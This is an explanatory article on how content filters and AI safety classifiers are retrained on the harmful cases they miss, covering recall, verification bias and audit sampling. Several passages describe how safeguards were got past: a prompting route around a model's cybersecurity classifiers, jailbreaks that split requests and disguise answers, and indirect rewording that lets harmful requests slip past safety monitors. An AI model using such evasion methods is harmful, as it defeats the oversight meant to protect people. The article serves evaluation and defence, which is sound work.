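# Retraining a safety classifier on the cases it missed

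## How a content filter's misses become its next training data

A content filter is a program that picks out messages, images or other items that look harmful enough to block or check. Online platforms use filters on posts and comments, and AI companies use them on users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words. A learned filter is a classifier, a statistical model that engineers train on examples labelled harmful or harmless until its output mostly matches the labels. In a post on the biology safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems that detect when a user asks the large model for something off limits, or when the large model produces something harmful.

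Every content filter lets some harmful material through. People find some of it, and the team that runs the filter trains a replacement on what they found. One drawback is that the old filter's errors determine which examples people can find.

### From a score to a decision

A learned filter gives each message a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for messages more likely to be harmful. The team then picks a threshold, and the filter flags every message that scores at or above it. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, describes a spam filter that gives one email a score of 0.99 and another 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder, but if the threshold is raised to 0.95 without changing the model, only the first does.

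Services handle flagged messages differently. A platform may send the message to a human reviewer, while Anthropic blocks a flagged request to Fable 5 and sends it to a less capable model. Everything the filter does not flag is its passed traffic.

Teams often set the threshold by what they can afford to flag. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, worked at Anthropic on filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They calibrated several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system ran silently alongside live traffic through December 2025 and flagged 0.05% of queries. It has two stages: a very cheap classifier scores everything, and only the 5.5% or so of traffic that looks suspicious goes on to a more expensive one.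 (So a harmful exchange with a low score at the first stage never reaches the better classifier at all.)

### An invented service with a million messages a day

An invented messaging service can illustrate the standard measures. It carries 1,000,000 messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful. Of the harmful messages, 800 are blunt, such as an open threat, and 200 are indirect, such as a threat that makes sense only to someone who knows the context. The filter flags 760 of the blunt messages and 40 of the indirect ones. It also flags 200 harmless messages.

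| Invented example, one day | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, bluntly worded | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Harmful, indirectly worded | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Harmless | 200 | 998,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of a body of traffic that is harmful, 0.1% in this case. The other measures compare the filter's flags with the truth. Write TP for harmful messages that the filter flags (800), FN for harmful messages that it passes (200), FP for harmless messages that it flags (200) and TN for harmless messages that it passes (998,800). Then

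$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{800}{1{,}000} = 80\%$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{800}{1{,}000} = 80\%$$

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{200}{999{,}000} \approx 0.02\%$$

Recall is the share of all harmful messages that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. The two are equal here only because the invented service has as many flagged messages as harmful ones. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags. Google teaches the same definitions but calls the false alarm rate the "false positive rate".

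The 200 harmful messages in the passed traffic are the missed cases. They make up about 1 in 5,000 of what passed.

Two papers define "false negative rate" differently. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a content-quality filter at Pinterest, uses it for the share of all target items that the filter misses, which is 100% minus recall. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) uses it for the share of passed traffic that is harmful. For the invented filter, the first definition gives 20% and the second gives 0.02%. Both figures are correct, though they differ by a factor of a thousand.

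Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless when harm is rare. The invented filter is right 99.96% of the time, but a filter that flagged nothing would be right 99.9% of the time. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, which Wei and colleagues argued should mean precision and recall. To show why, they ran a deliberately crude filter of ten keywords over 1.7 million real comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but removing nothing would have given about 94%. Its precision was 58% and its recall 33%, so two thirds of the toxic comments stayed up, and the prevalence of toxicity fell only from 5.9% before filtering to 4.1% after.

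These definitions also help with reading company announcements. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that looks for images of child sexual abuse. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in the company's early internal evaluations, the classifier identified about as many abusive images as the existing system while giving reviewers 48% fewer images to look at. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to be abusive. This mostly follows from the other two results, because finding about the same number of abusive images among roughly half as many flagged images roughly doubles precision. Recall stayed about the same, but the comparison can't establish what it was, because that requires a count of the abusive images that both systems missed.

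### The loop

The loop starts when a deployed filter passes some messages and flags others. Reviewers sort the flagged messages into real harm and false alarms, though services that block automatically may review less. At the invented service, this review produces 1,000 labelled messages a day, 800 of them harmful. The other 999,000 messages go to their recipients, and by default nobody on the team looks at them.

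Pinterest's system clearly shows this imbalance, though it targets low-quality content rather than harm. Reviewers see the items that the model escalates. People label the items it passes mainly through a random audit, for which the team samples those items with known probabilities.

Some missed cases are later found through a discovery channel, such as a complaint from a recipient, an audit that happens to sample the case, or a second model that gives it a high score when run over stored traffic. For its weapons-related filters, Anthropic lists a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who find ways around the filter), offline classifiers that run after the fact, and partnerships for sharing threat intelligence. A missed case that has been found and labeled is a known miss. Known misses are rarely a fair sample of all missed cases.

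*Civil Society in the Loop* (2025) describes a design for a tool that monitors Telegram channels and lets users correct the classifier's label where they read the post. The tool stores each correction with the original classification, building a dataset for refining and re-testing the classifier. Because users disagree, someone has to resolve conflicting corrections before they can be treated as true labels.

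The team then adds the known misses to its training data, trains a new filter, tests it and replaces the old one. OpenAI's early moderation system worked in broadly similar rounds, using the current model's scores to help select which traffic people would label for the next model.

From then on, the new filter determines which items can be missed and which ones reviewers see. As Gao and colleagues put it, "the model changes what gets observed." On the uncertain slice of traffic that Pinterest's model handles, the new model let 41.99% of items pass automatically, up from 20.48% under its predecessor. This increase was the purpose of the change, and the estimated miss rate also fell slightly. But the share of items going to reviewers by default dropped from about 80% to 58%, so a larger part of what the next model could learn from now depends on audits.

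In the summer of 2026, a single report led Anthropic to train a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5. The report, from Amazon, described a way of prompting the model past its existing classifiers. Anthropic (2026) considered the exposed behaviour borderline, since it was routine defensive work that the filter blocked only out of caution, but trained the new classifier to block it anyway. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the company conceded that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The retraining thus reduced misses but increased false positives. Anthropic has since opened a programme for security researchers to submit further bypasses, and it expects to change its classifiers as it learns from their use.

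### Why teams retrain on misses

The plainest reason is that missed cases are the errors with victims. A false alarm costs somebody a delay or an appeal, which can matter a good deal, but a missed threat reaches the person it threatens. (The Fable 5 case is a reminder that not every miss is grave.)

Scarcity is the other big reason. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes how OpenAI built its early moderation filter, reports that only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. At those rates, a team labelling 10,000 random prompts can expect about four examples of self-harm and perhaps two of threatening hate. Missed cases are scarcer still, since the filter has already removed most of the harmful messages. In the invented example, labelling 10,000 random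 messages that the filter passed would turn up two missed cases. A user who reports a missed case gives the team an example it would otherwise have to label thousands of messages to find.

Flagged messages take almost no extra effort to collect, but training only on confirmed flags would mostly teach the new filter what the old one already recognised. In the invented example, the filter flags 800 harmful messages a day and misses 200. Indirect wording makes up 20% of all the harmful messages, but only 40 of the 800 flagged ones (5%) and 160 of the 200 missed ones (80%). The filter's overall recall is 80%, but its recall is 95% on blunt messages and only 20% on indirect ones. Indirect wording is therefore its blind spot, a kind of harmful content that it rarely detects.

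A team can catch some of the missed cases by lowering the threshold, and some teams do. Anthropic says in its post on redeploying Fable 5 that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. But when harm is rare, false alarms add up quickly. Suppose the invented service lowered its threshold until the false alarm rate rose from 0.02% to 0.1%. The filter would then flag 999 harmless messages a day, up from 200. Even if the change caught all 200 missed cases, which is optimistic, precision would fall from 80% to about 50%. A lower threshold also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, which retraining can change. If an indirect threat scores below a thousand harmless jokes, lowering the threshold far enough to catch it means flagging the jokes too.

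Labelled misses can be used for more than training. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a moderation system that compares each new item with a library of past cases. Each stored case that is similar enough to the new item counts as a vote. Reviewed cases from the moderation logs go into the library in batches if agreement on a sample of their labels is at least 95%, and the model needs no retraining. The library still depends on which cases come to light, and the system doesn't change how a team finds its misses.

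No team finds every harmful message its filter misses. If the invented team found all 200 each day and added them to the 800 it had already flagged, its data would show the day's harmful messages in their true proportions, and much of the difficulty would go away. Instead, it has some known misses, from whichever channels it runs, and has to work out how many more are in the passed traffic. It also has to ask whether a new filter trained on the known misses learns to recognize, say, indirect threats in general or only the particular phrases that users reported. The new filter will miss cases too, so the team has to ask whether repeating the procedure closes the gaps or makes the blind spots worse, as Gao and colleagues warn can happen with naive retraining on whatever feedback comes in.

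## Which missed cases come to light

Missed cases are found mainly through user reports, incident investigations, paid testers who attack the filter, random audits, and second models that recheck the traffic the filter passed. Each of these channels catches some kinds of misses far more often than others, and some produce much better labels.

### What each channel picks up

User reports are easy to collect, but recipients only report messages they object to. Someone who receives a threat has a reason to report it, but two people arranging an illegal sale don't, and neither does a chatbot user who got the dangerous answer they asked for. A reviewer also has to agree that the reported message is harmful. The recipient of an indirect threat may understand it, but a reviewer without the context may close the report as harmless.

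Some users report harmless messages, out of confusion or spite. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) simulated a similar problem with a classifier that sorts emails and news articles by topic and keeps training on corrections from five users. Some simulated users always gave the right label, some answered at random, and some consistently mixed up particular topics. The researchers gave each user a trust score, which was the share of that user's labels that matched the classifier's. They ignored users who scored too low. This wouldn't work for a report button, because people who report a passed message always disagree with the filter and would all score zero, whereas the simulated users also labelled documents that the classifier had got right. A team could instead score reporters by how often reviewers confirm their reports, though that would favour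 people who report blunt messages.

An incident investigation starts from harm that has already surfaced, such as an arrest or a hacked company, and works back through the logs to the messages behind it. Investigators can read whole conversations and know what the messages led to, so they can find indirect messages that no recipient reported. They will rarely find an attempt that failed, or one whose victim never traced the harm back to the service. (Knowing the outcome can also make the label less useful for training. If a message looks harmless without that knowledge, a filter that reads only the message has little to learn from it.)

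Paid testers find misses by deliberately attacking the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to find a single prompting strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers with a rubric for each question. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as one from a model without safeguards. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one "high-risk vulnerability" in the final system, defined as an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions.

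This is decent evidence that the system is hard to break, but nobody can calculate recall from it, because the testers' attempts aren't a sample of what real users send. Some successful attacks are also too awkward for ordinary use. Two that split up requests and disguised the answers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The result also depends on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme tested an earlier version and found no attack that drew answers to all eight questions in nearly full detail. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks (strategies that work on most questions in a domain), using automated tools and substantial effort.

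A random audit doesn't depend on anybody noticing harm first, so it finds blunt and indirect misses in their true proportions, but it finds few of them. At the invented service, where 10,000 labels turn up about two missed cases, a kind of harm that made up 1% of the misses would take around 500,000 labels to find once. Audits are therefore more useful for estimating how many misses remain than for collecting them. The accuracy of the labels also depends on the people who assign them, who usually have the message and a set of guidelines but not the context.

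A second model can score all the passed traffic and send the highest-scoring messages to human reviewers. This finds misses much faster than an audit, as long as the second model can recognise what the first one missed. But its labels can be poor. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a chatbot's response is harmful. They took 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and that Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, had flagged as unsafe or controversial. Two people read them, and by the final human label only 13.3% were harmful (95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). A team that added all 60 to its training data as known misses would have mislabelled about 52 of them.

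The human labels weren't very reliable either. Across all 200 audited responses, the two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When they disagreed, one designated annotator's label was final. If a harmful label from either annotator had been enough to count a response as harmful, the share would have been 33.3%. No response that Jev had confidently passed got a harmful label from both.

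### Two selections in a row

A known miss has got through two selections. First the filter passed it, and then a channel found it. Write $x$ for the content of a message and $y=1$ if the message is harmful. The probability that a harmful message ends up as a known miss is

$$P(\text{passed} \mid x)\;\times\;P(\text{found} \mid x,\; y=1,\; \text{passed})$$

The first factor doesn't depend on $y$, because the filter uses only the content. With a fixed threshold, it is 0 or 1 for any single message, and its average over a group of messages is the share that passed. The second factor does depend on $y$, since people report messages because they find them harmful.

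Suppose the invented service relies on user reports, and that these lead to 30 of the 40 blunt misses and 20 of the 160 indirect ones. The service then has 50 known misses. Its apparent recall, which is recall computed as if the known misses were all the misses, is

$$\frac{800}{800+50} = \frac{800}{850} \approx 94.1\%$$

The true figure is 80%.

| Invented example, one day | Flagged | Missed | Known misses | Apparent recall | True recall |
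|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluntly worded | 760 | 40 | 30 | 96.2% | 95% |
| Indirectly worded | 40 | 160 | 20 | 66.7% | 20% |
| All harmful messages | 800 | 200 | 50 | 94.1% | 80% |

Almost all of the error comes from the indirect messages. The apparent figure is about a point too high for blunt messages, but more than three times the true figure for indirect ones.

The known misses are also not representative of everything the filter misses. Blunt messages make up 60% of the known misses but only 20% of all misses. A careful team would still notice that the filter has trouble with indirect messages, which make up 20% of all harmful messages and 40% of the known misses. But the team would underestimate the trouble, because indirect messages make up 80% of all misses.

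Apparent recall can also change while the filter stays the same. If a better report form doubled the number of indirect misses found from 20 to 40, apparent recall would fall to about 92%. If the form broke and no reports arrived, apparent recall would rise to 100%. A team that judges its filter by this number therefore has a reason not to look for misses.

### Verification bias and selective labels

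Doctors have dealt with the same problem for decades. Men usually get a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test for a protein called PSA comes back above some level, such as 4 ng/ml. Few men below the cutoff get a biopsy, so there is little information about how many of them have cancer. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses this as its standard example of verification bias, the error that arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive check. This bias usually makes sensitivity, the medical word for recall, look too high.

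Verification bias can have a large effect. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* looked at a needle test for breast cancer. The standard correction for the bias lowered the test's estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%, but barely changed the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. Researchers often overlook the problem. One review described in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

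The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, estimates how many unverified patients have the disease from the proportion of verified patients who have it, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains. With a single test, it assumes that test-negative patients who didn't have a biopsy have the disease at the same rate as those who did. That is reasonable if, apart from the test result, doctors chose whom to biopsy for reasons unrelated to the disease.

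Applying the harm rate among user-reported messages to all passed messages badly overestimates the number of missed cases. Suppose recipients at the invented service reported 100 passed messages and reviewers confirmed 50 of them as harmful. Applying that 50% rate to all 999,000 passed messages would give an estimate of 499,500 missed cases, when there are only 200. Recipients reported those 100 messages because they looked harmful, so the harm rate among them can't be used to estimate the rate among the rest.

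Machine-learning researchers call a broader version of the problem "selective labels". *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines it as a situation in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome, and credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in 2017. Their main example was bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also works through. A court wants to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial or commit another crime if released, but nobody can observe this if a judge detains the defendant.

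A content filter's decisions are, in one respect, easier to check than decisions to detain a defendant. If the service stores the messages that the filter passed, someone can read them later, whereas nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved on release.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Some selection is fairly harmless, because a team can undo it with weights. Let $R=1$ if somebody labels a message. Weights work if

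$$P(R=1 \mid x, y) = P(R=1 \mid x) > 0$$

The equality means that, among messages with the same recorded features, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to get a label. Statisticians call this "missing at random". The inequality means that every kind of message has some chance of getting a label. For example, if reviewers label a random 10% of high-scoring passed messages and a random 1% of low-scoring ones, each labelled message from the first group counts ten times and each from the second a hundred times. The weighted sample then has the right proportions on average.

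The filter's own selection meets the equality because it depends only on the content of the message, which the team has on record. But it fails the inequality if reviewers label only what it flags. Messages below the threshold then have zero probability of getting a label, and no weight can be computed from a probability of zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on labelled cases has to extrapolate to the rest, and may get them wrong.

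The equality doesn't hold for user reports. Whether somebody reports a message depends on whether it is harmful, and often on what the recipient knows about the sender, which isn't in the message. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats such unrecorded features as a separate variable that can influence both the true label and the decision that reveals it. Two messages with identical text can then differ both in how harmful they are and in how likely anyone is to report them.

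The team cannot fix this by reweighting the known cases alone. In the invented example, it has 20 known indirect misses. Those could be 12.5% of 160 misses, half of 40, or 2% of 1,000. The team sees only the product of the number of misses and the reporting rate, and it cannot separate the two by studying those 20 messages. If it knew that users report 75% of blunt misses and 12.5% of indirect ones, it could divide the 30 known blunt misses by 0.75 and the 20 indirect ones by 0.125 to recover the true totals of 40 and 160. But it would have to get those rates from another source, such as a random audit or the overlap between two channels.

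Failing that, a team can settle for a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) assumes a limit on how much the average outcome can differ between selected and unselected cases with the same recorded features, then calculates the best and worst values consistent with that limit. The invented team might similarly assume that users report at least one in ten indirect misses. There would then be between 20 and 200 such misses, and recall on indirect messages would be between 17% and 67%. The true recall of 20% is inside that range, but so are many much higher values, and the lower end is only as reliable as the assumption.

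The 2026 paper *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* draws a similar distinction for a more general problem. It gives exact answers only when labels are missing at random and every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. When a decision-maker acts on information that isn't in the records, the paper gives only partial results, and only for a specific choice of loss functions.

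Even a sound correction needs enough verified misses. In the simulation study on prostate testing, the available corrections were inadequate when there were few false negatives. A good filter also produces few false negatives, so a correction has to scale up a handful of missed cases, and each one changes the result a lot.

### Filters that miss the same things

Running a second model over the passed traffic might avoid these problems, because it can score every message without waiting for a recipient to complain. Its usefulness depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first model.

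Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this on 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request came in three versions with the same aim: an indirect one that implied it, a direct one that stated it plainly, and a blunt one that stated it with nothing softened. One version was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 and judged the aim unchanged in 97% and 100% of cases. They mostly agreed on which version was indirect but often couldn't put the direct and blunt versions in the intended order, so comparing the indirect version with the other two is more reliable than comparing the direct and blunt versions with each other.

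Karne then sent every version to a chatbot, Gemma-4-31B, eight times, and counted a request as answered if the chatbot complied at least once. It answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 86% of these 344, and human annotators judged nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful. The automated labels undercounted harm here, whereas Qwen3Guard's flags overcounted it in the Jev audit, so a team can't assume that automated labels always err in the same direction.

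Karne then tested seven filters. Four use the text, and three use the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Karne set each threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The first two columns below give recall on the indirect versions. The last column gives the number of requests, out of 344, that had at least one version that the filter let through and the chatbot answered.

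| Filter | Recall on requests the chatbot refused | Recall on requests it answered | Passed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every filter did worse on the requests that the chatbot answered, which are the ones where a miss does damage. Blunter wording also made every filter flag more. Llama Guard 3 went from flagging 15% of indirect requests to 94% of blunt ones. A looser threshold helped less than one might hope: even at a 10% false alarm rate, the four text filters on average still passed more than a third of the 344. When Karne recalibrated the filters on a second set of harmless prompts, the gap between refused and answered requests widened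 for all seven. (The requests were all in English and one turn long, and they came from benchmarks rather than live traffic, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to a real service.)

Combining filters barely helped. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 of the 344 when a flag from either one counted. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of the harmless prompts, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116. For a fair comparison, Karne raised both thresholds until the pair together flagged no more than 1% of harmless prompts. The pair then let through 163, more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard let through alone. Combining all seven filters this way was worse, with 184 let through. Averaging two filters' scores, instead of flagging when either did, beat the best single filter for only one of the 21 pairs, which let through 133.

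Karne's explanation, that the filters miss the same kinds of request, is right, but the shared false alarm budget matters too. If the misses of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard within the 344 had been unrelated, the pair would still have passed about 149, hardly better than 153. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed requests together more often than unrelated errors would predict, but by 23 requests at most. So the filters don't all miss exactly the same requests within this group, but the whole group is hard for them, and even the best of the seven passed 44% of it. Splitting a small budget between two filters that are both weak on indirect wording makes each weaker on it.

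Lee and colleagues found more overlap in individual errors. They used 267 chatbot responses that people had labelled harmful. Jev passed 30 of them with at least 93% confidence. The researchers set the confidence cutoffs of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard so that each model was unsure about the same share of responses as Jev. Llama Guard 3 then confidently passed 29 harmful responses and WildGuard 33. Llama Guard 3 also confidently passed 15 of the 30 that Jev missed, and WildGuard passed 16. If the errors were unrelated, each model would have shared only about three or four misses with Jev ($30 \times 29/267 \approx 3.3$ and $30 \times 33/267 \approx 3.7$). A newer version of Jev still had 29 confident misses on the same data.

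A team that looked for Jev's confident misses by checking only the responses Llama Guard 3 flagged or scored as uncertain would therefore fail to find about half of them. Both models may miss some of these because the responses are hard to classify, since people struggled with the same sort of case in the separate audit. It's difficult to tell whether both models are wrong or the label is disputed without having several people read the responses.

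Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence on the other side when they compared a linear probe, a simple classifier on the chatbot's activations, with two separate language models trained as filters. On attacks from human testers, the two language models' scores agreed more with each other than the probe's scores did with the small model's. Averaging the probe with the small model also worked better than averaging the two language models. Karne's probes, by contrast, had wider gaps than most of the text filters. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Karne trained probes on 3,000 general prompts and tested them on requests alone, while Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on a large set of full exchanges about one domain. Combining classifiers that read different inputs probably does help, but a team would have to measure how much on its own missed cases.

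### Cases that never reach the second stage

The order in which filters run can create another blind spot. In the two-stage cascade that Anthropic described in January 2026, the first stage is a linear probe that takes little compute, and the second is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combines their scores only for the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates. For everything else, the probe's decision stands.

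A cascade's recall is the product of two shares:

$$P(\text{escalated} \mid \text{harmful}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{harmful, escalated})$$

If the first stage escalates 90% of harmful exchanges, the system can't catch more than 90%, however good the second stage is. The second stage's verdicts can't help find the remaining 10%, because it never receives those exchanges. A team that studied only escalated traffic would see the second stage's mistakes but not the harmful exchanges the first stage missed.

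The first stage's threshold can inherit the limits of internal testing. In an earlier version of the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of examples from their internal attack data. This is sensible, but it protects best against attacks that testers had already thought of. An unfamiliar kind of attack could score below the threshold and never reach the second stage.

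One remedy is to also send a random share of low-scoring traffic to the second stage. How much this finds depends on the second model. Jev is often used in a similar arrangement, where only the responses it classifies with low confidence go to a stronger model. In the human audit, ten responses that Jev had passed with high confidence had a final label of harmful. Lee and colleagues gave these ten to other models. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model in their experiments, caught none, and the far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one. Ten borderline cases are too few to give a reliable rate. GPT-4o-mini did much better on the responses that Jev had classified with low confidence. It caught seven of the nine that people had labelled harmful, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

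## Estimating how many cases the filter misses

To calculate its filter's recall, the invented team needs to know how many harmful messages the filter missed, including those nobody has found. Reviewers have confirmed that 800 of the day's flagged messages are harmful, so if the filter missed $M$ others, its recall is $800/(800+M)$. The true value of $M$ is 200, but the team doesn't know that. Counting only the 50 known misses would give a recall of 94%, well above the true 80%.

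### Labelling a random sample of what passed

The plainest method is to draw $n$ of the $N$ passed messages at random, label them and scale up. If $k$ of them are harmful, the estimate is

$$\hat M = N\,\frac{k}{n}$$

This works if every passed message has the same chance of selection and reviewers label correctly. It has a big advantage over some cheaper methods because it requires no assumptions about who reports messages or what the misses look like.

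The trouble is the number of labels. To land within a relative error $e$ of the truth 95% of the time, the team needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96}{e}\right)^2 \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the share of passed messages that are harmful. (The 1.96 is the number of standard errors either side of the mean that cover 95% of a normal distribution.) At the invented service $p$ is 200/999,000, so an error of 20% takes about 480,000 labels. That is nearly half the day's passed traffic. A sample that covers so much of the traffic is more accurate than the formula assumes, and the usual correction for a finite population, $n/(1+n/N)$, brings the number down to about 324,000. The team would still have to read a third of everything.

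Wei and colleagues do the same calculation for other cases. When 0.1% of the passed items are harmful, estimating that rate to within 20% of its true value takes 95,941 labels. Estimating it to within 10% takes 383,762, because halving the error quadruples the number of labels needed.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many misses the sample contains. Estimating the number of missed cases to within 20% requires about 96 misses in the sample, whether misses are common or rare, and the other labels are needed only to find them. Estimating it to within 50% requires only about 15 misses, which would take 77,000 labels to find at the invented service.

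An error of 50% sounds useless, but recall is less sensitive than the count of misses:

$$\text{relative error in recall} \approx (1-\text{recall}) \times \text{relative error in } M$$

If $M$ is between 100 and 300, the filter's recall is between 73% and 89%. This range is wide, but it rules out the apparent figure of 94%. The team can spread the 77,000 labels over a month, at about 2,600 a day, if a monthly average is enough and neither the filter nor the traffic changes much in that time.

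Small audits often find nothing. In a random sample of 10,000 passed messages, the team can expect two misses, but about one such sample in seven will contain none. The probability of finding none in $n$ labels is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

which drops below 5% once $np$ exceeds 3. So an audit that finds nothing rules out, with 95% confidence, any harm rate above $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An empty audit of 10,000 messages still allows about 300 misses a day, and a recall as low as 73%. An empty audit of 3,000 messages allows about 1,000 misses and a recall of 44%. A team that reports "we checked 3,000 messages and found no harm" may therefore be running a filter that misses more than half of it.

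### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

A second model can make the search cheaper by scoring all the passed traffic first. Suppose that the top 1% by score, 9,990 messages, holds 150 of the invented filter's misses, and that the other 989,010 messages hold 50. The team labels 5,000 messages from each group, or stratum, and adds up the scaled results:

$$\hat M = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

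Here $N_h$ is the size of stratum $h$, and $k_h$ is the number of harmful messages among the $n_h$ labelled ones. Each labelled message counts for $N_h/n_h$ messages, which is the inverse of its chance of selection. A message from the top 1% therefore counts for 2 messages, and one from the rest counts for 198. The same weights can correct a training set. Even a quite inaccurate second model would not bias the estimate, because people still decide which messages are harmful.

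In the top 1%, the team can expect to find 75 misses, which gives an estimated total of 150 there, give or take 24. In the rest, it will most likely find none, since 5,000 labels there contain only a quarter of a miss on average. Even if it finds none, the rule of three means there could still be up to about 590 misses in the rest. The filter's total could then be 150 misses, for a recall of 84%, or as many as 740, for a recall of 52%.

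If the team finds one miss in the large stratum, its estimate rises by 198, from about 150 to about 350. The method is unbiased, so the estimates would average 200 over many audits, but any single estimate is unlikely to be near 200.

Even so, the split helps. With 10,000 labels, it gives a standard error of about 100 misses, compared with about 141 for a plain random sample, which would need roughly twice as many labels to match it. The textbook rule, known as Neyman allocation, does better. It sets the number of labels in each stratum in proportion to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $p_h$ is the stratum's harm rate. At the invented service, this puts only about 1,500 labels in the top 1% and 8,500 in the rest, and the standard error falls to about 82. Most of the labels go to the stratum with the fewest misses because most of the uncertainty is there. A split in proportion to size would put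 100 labels in the top 1% and leave the standard error at about 141, no better than a plain random sample.

The team doesn't know the harm rates in advance, so it has to estimate them from a pilot. Wei and colleagues tried this on their keyword filter. They labelled a few comments in each stratum, added one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one to each pilot so that no stratum appeared entirely toxic or entirely harmless, and used the resulting estimates to divide the remaining labels among the strata. The best arrangements needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, and the worst did no better than random. At lower prevalence, extra strata stopped helping because each had too few pilot labels.

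In *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility*, Hochberg, Scovel and colleagues had to estimate a script's errors from a sample that contained none. They wanted to know how many of 45,820 items in an electronic edition of the US Federal Register were real documents rather than title pages, indexes and the like. A random sample of 200 left them uncertain by more than 3,100 documents. Sorting the collection into two piles with a short script and sampling from each cut the uncertainty to under 1,000. All 15 items they read from the pile of apparent junk were junk, and all 185 from the other pile were real, but they had seen the script make mistakes in both piles. Their method combines the labels with their prior expectations about each pile, so a perfect sample doesn't produce an estimate of exactly zero errors.

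The invented team could use a prior in the same way, perhaps from earlier audits, to lower the limit of 590. The new limit would depend on how good the prior was, which is a drawback if the team is worried about a new kind of harm that earlier audits could not have found.

### Pinterest's daily audit

Instead of dividing traffic into a few strata, a team can give every item its own chance of selection. This is importance sampling, and Pinterest has used it for over a year to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. It counts views instead of items, so a violating post that a million people saw matters more than one that nobody opened. If item $j$ had $C_j$ views, and $Y_j$ is 1 when it violates a policy and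 0 otherwise, the target is

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Each day the system gives every item a sampling weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

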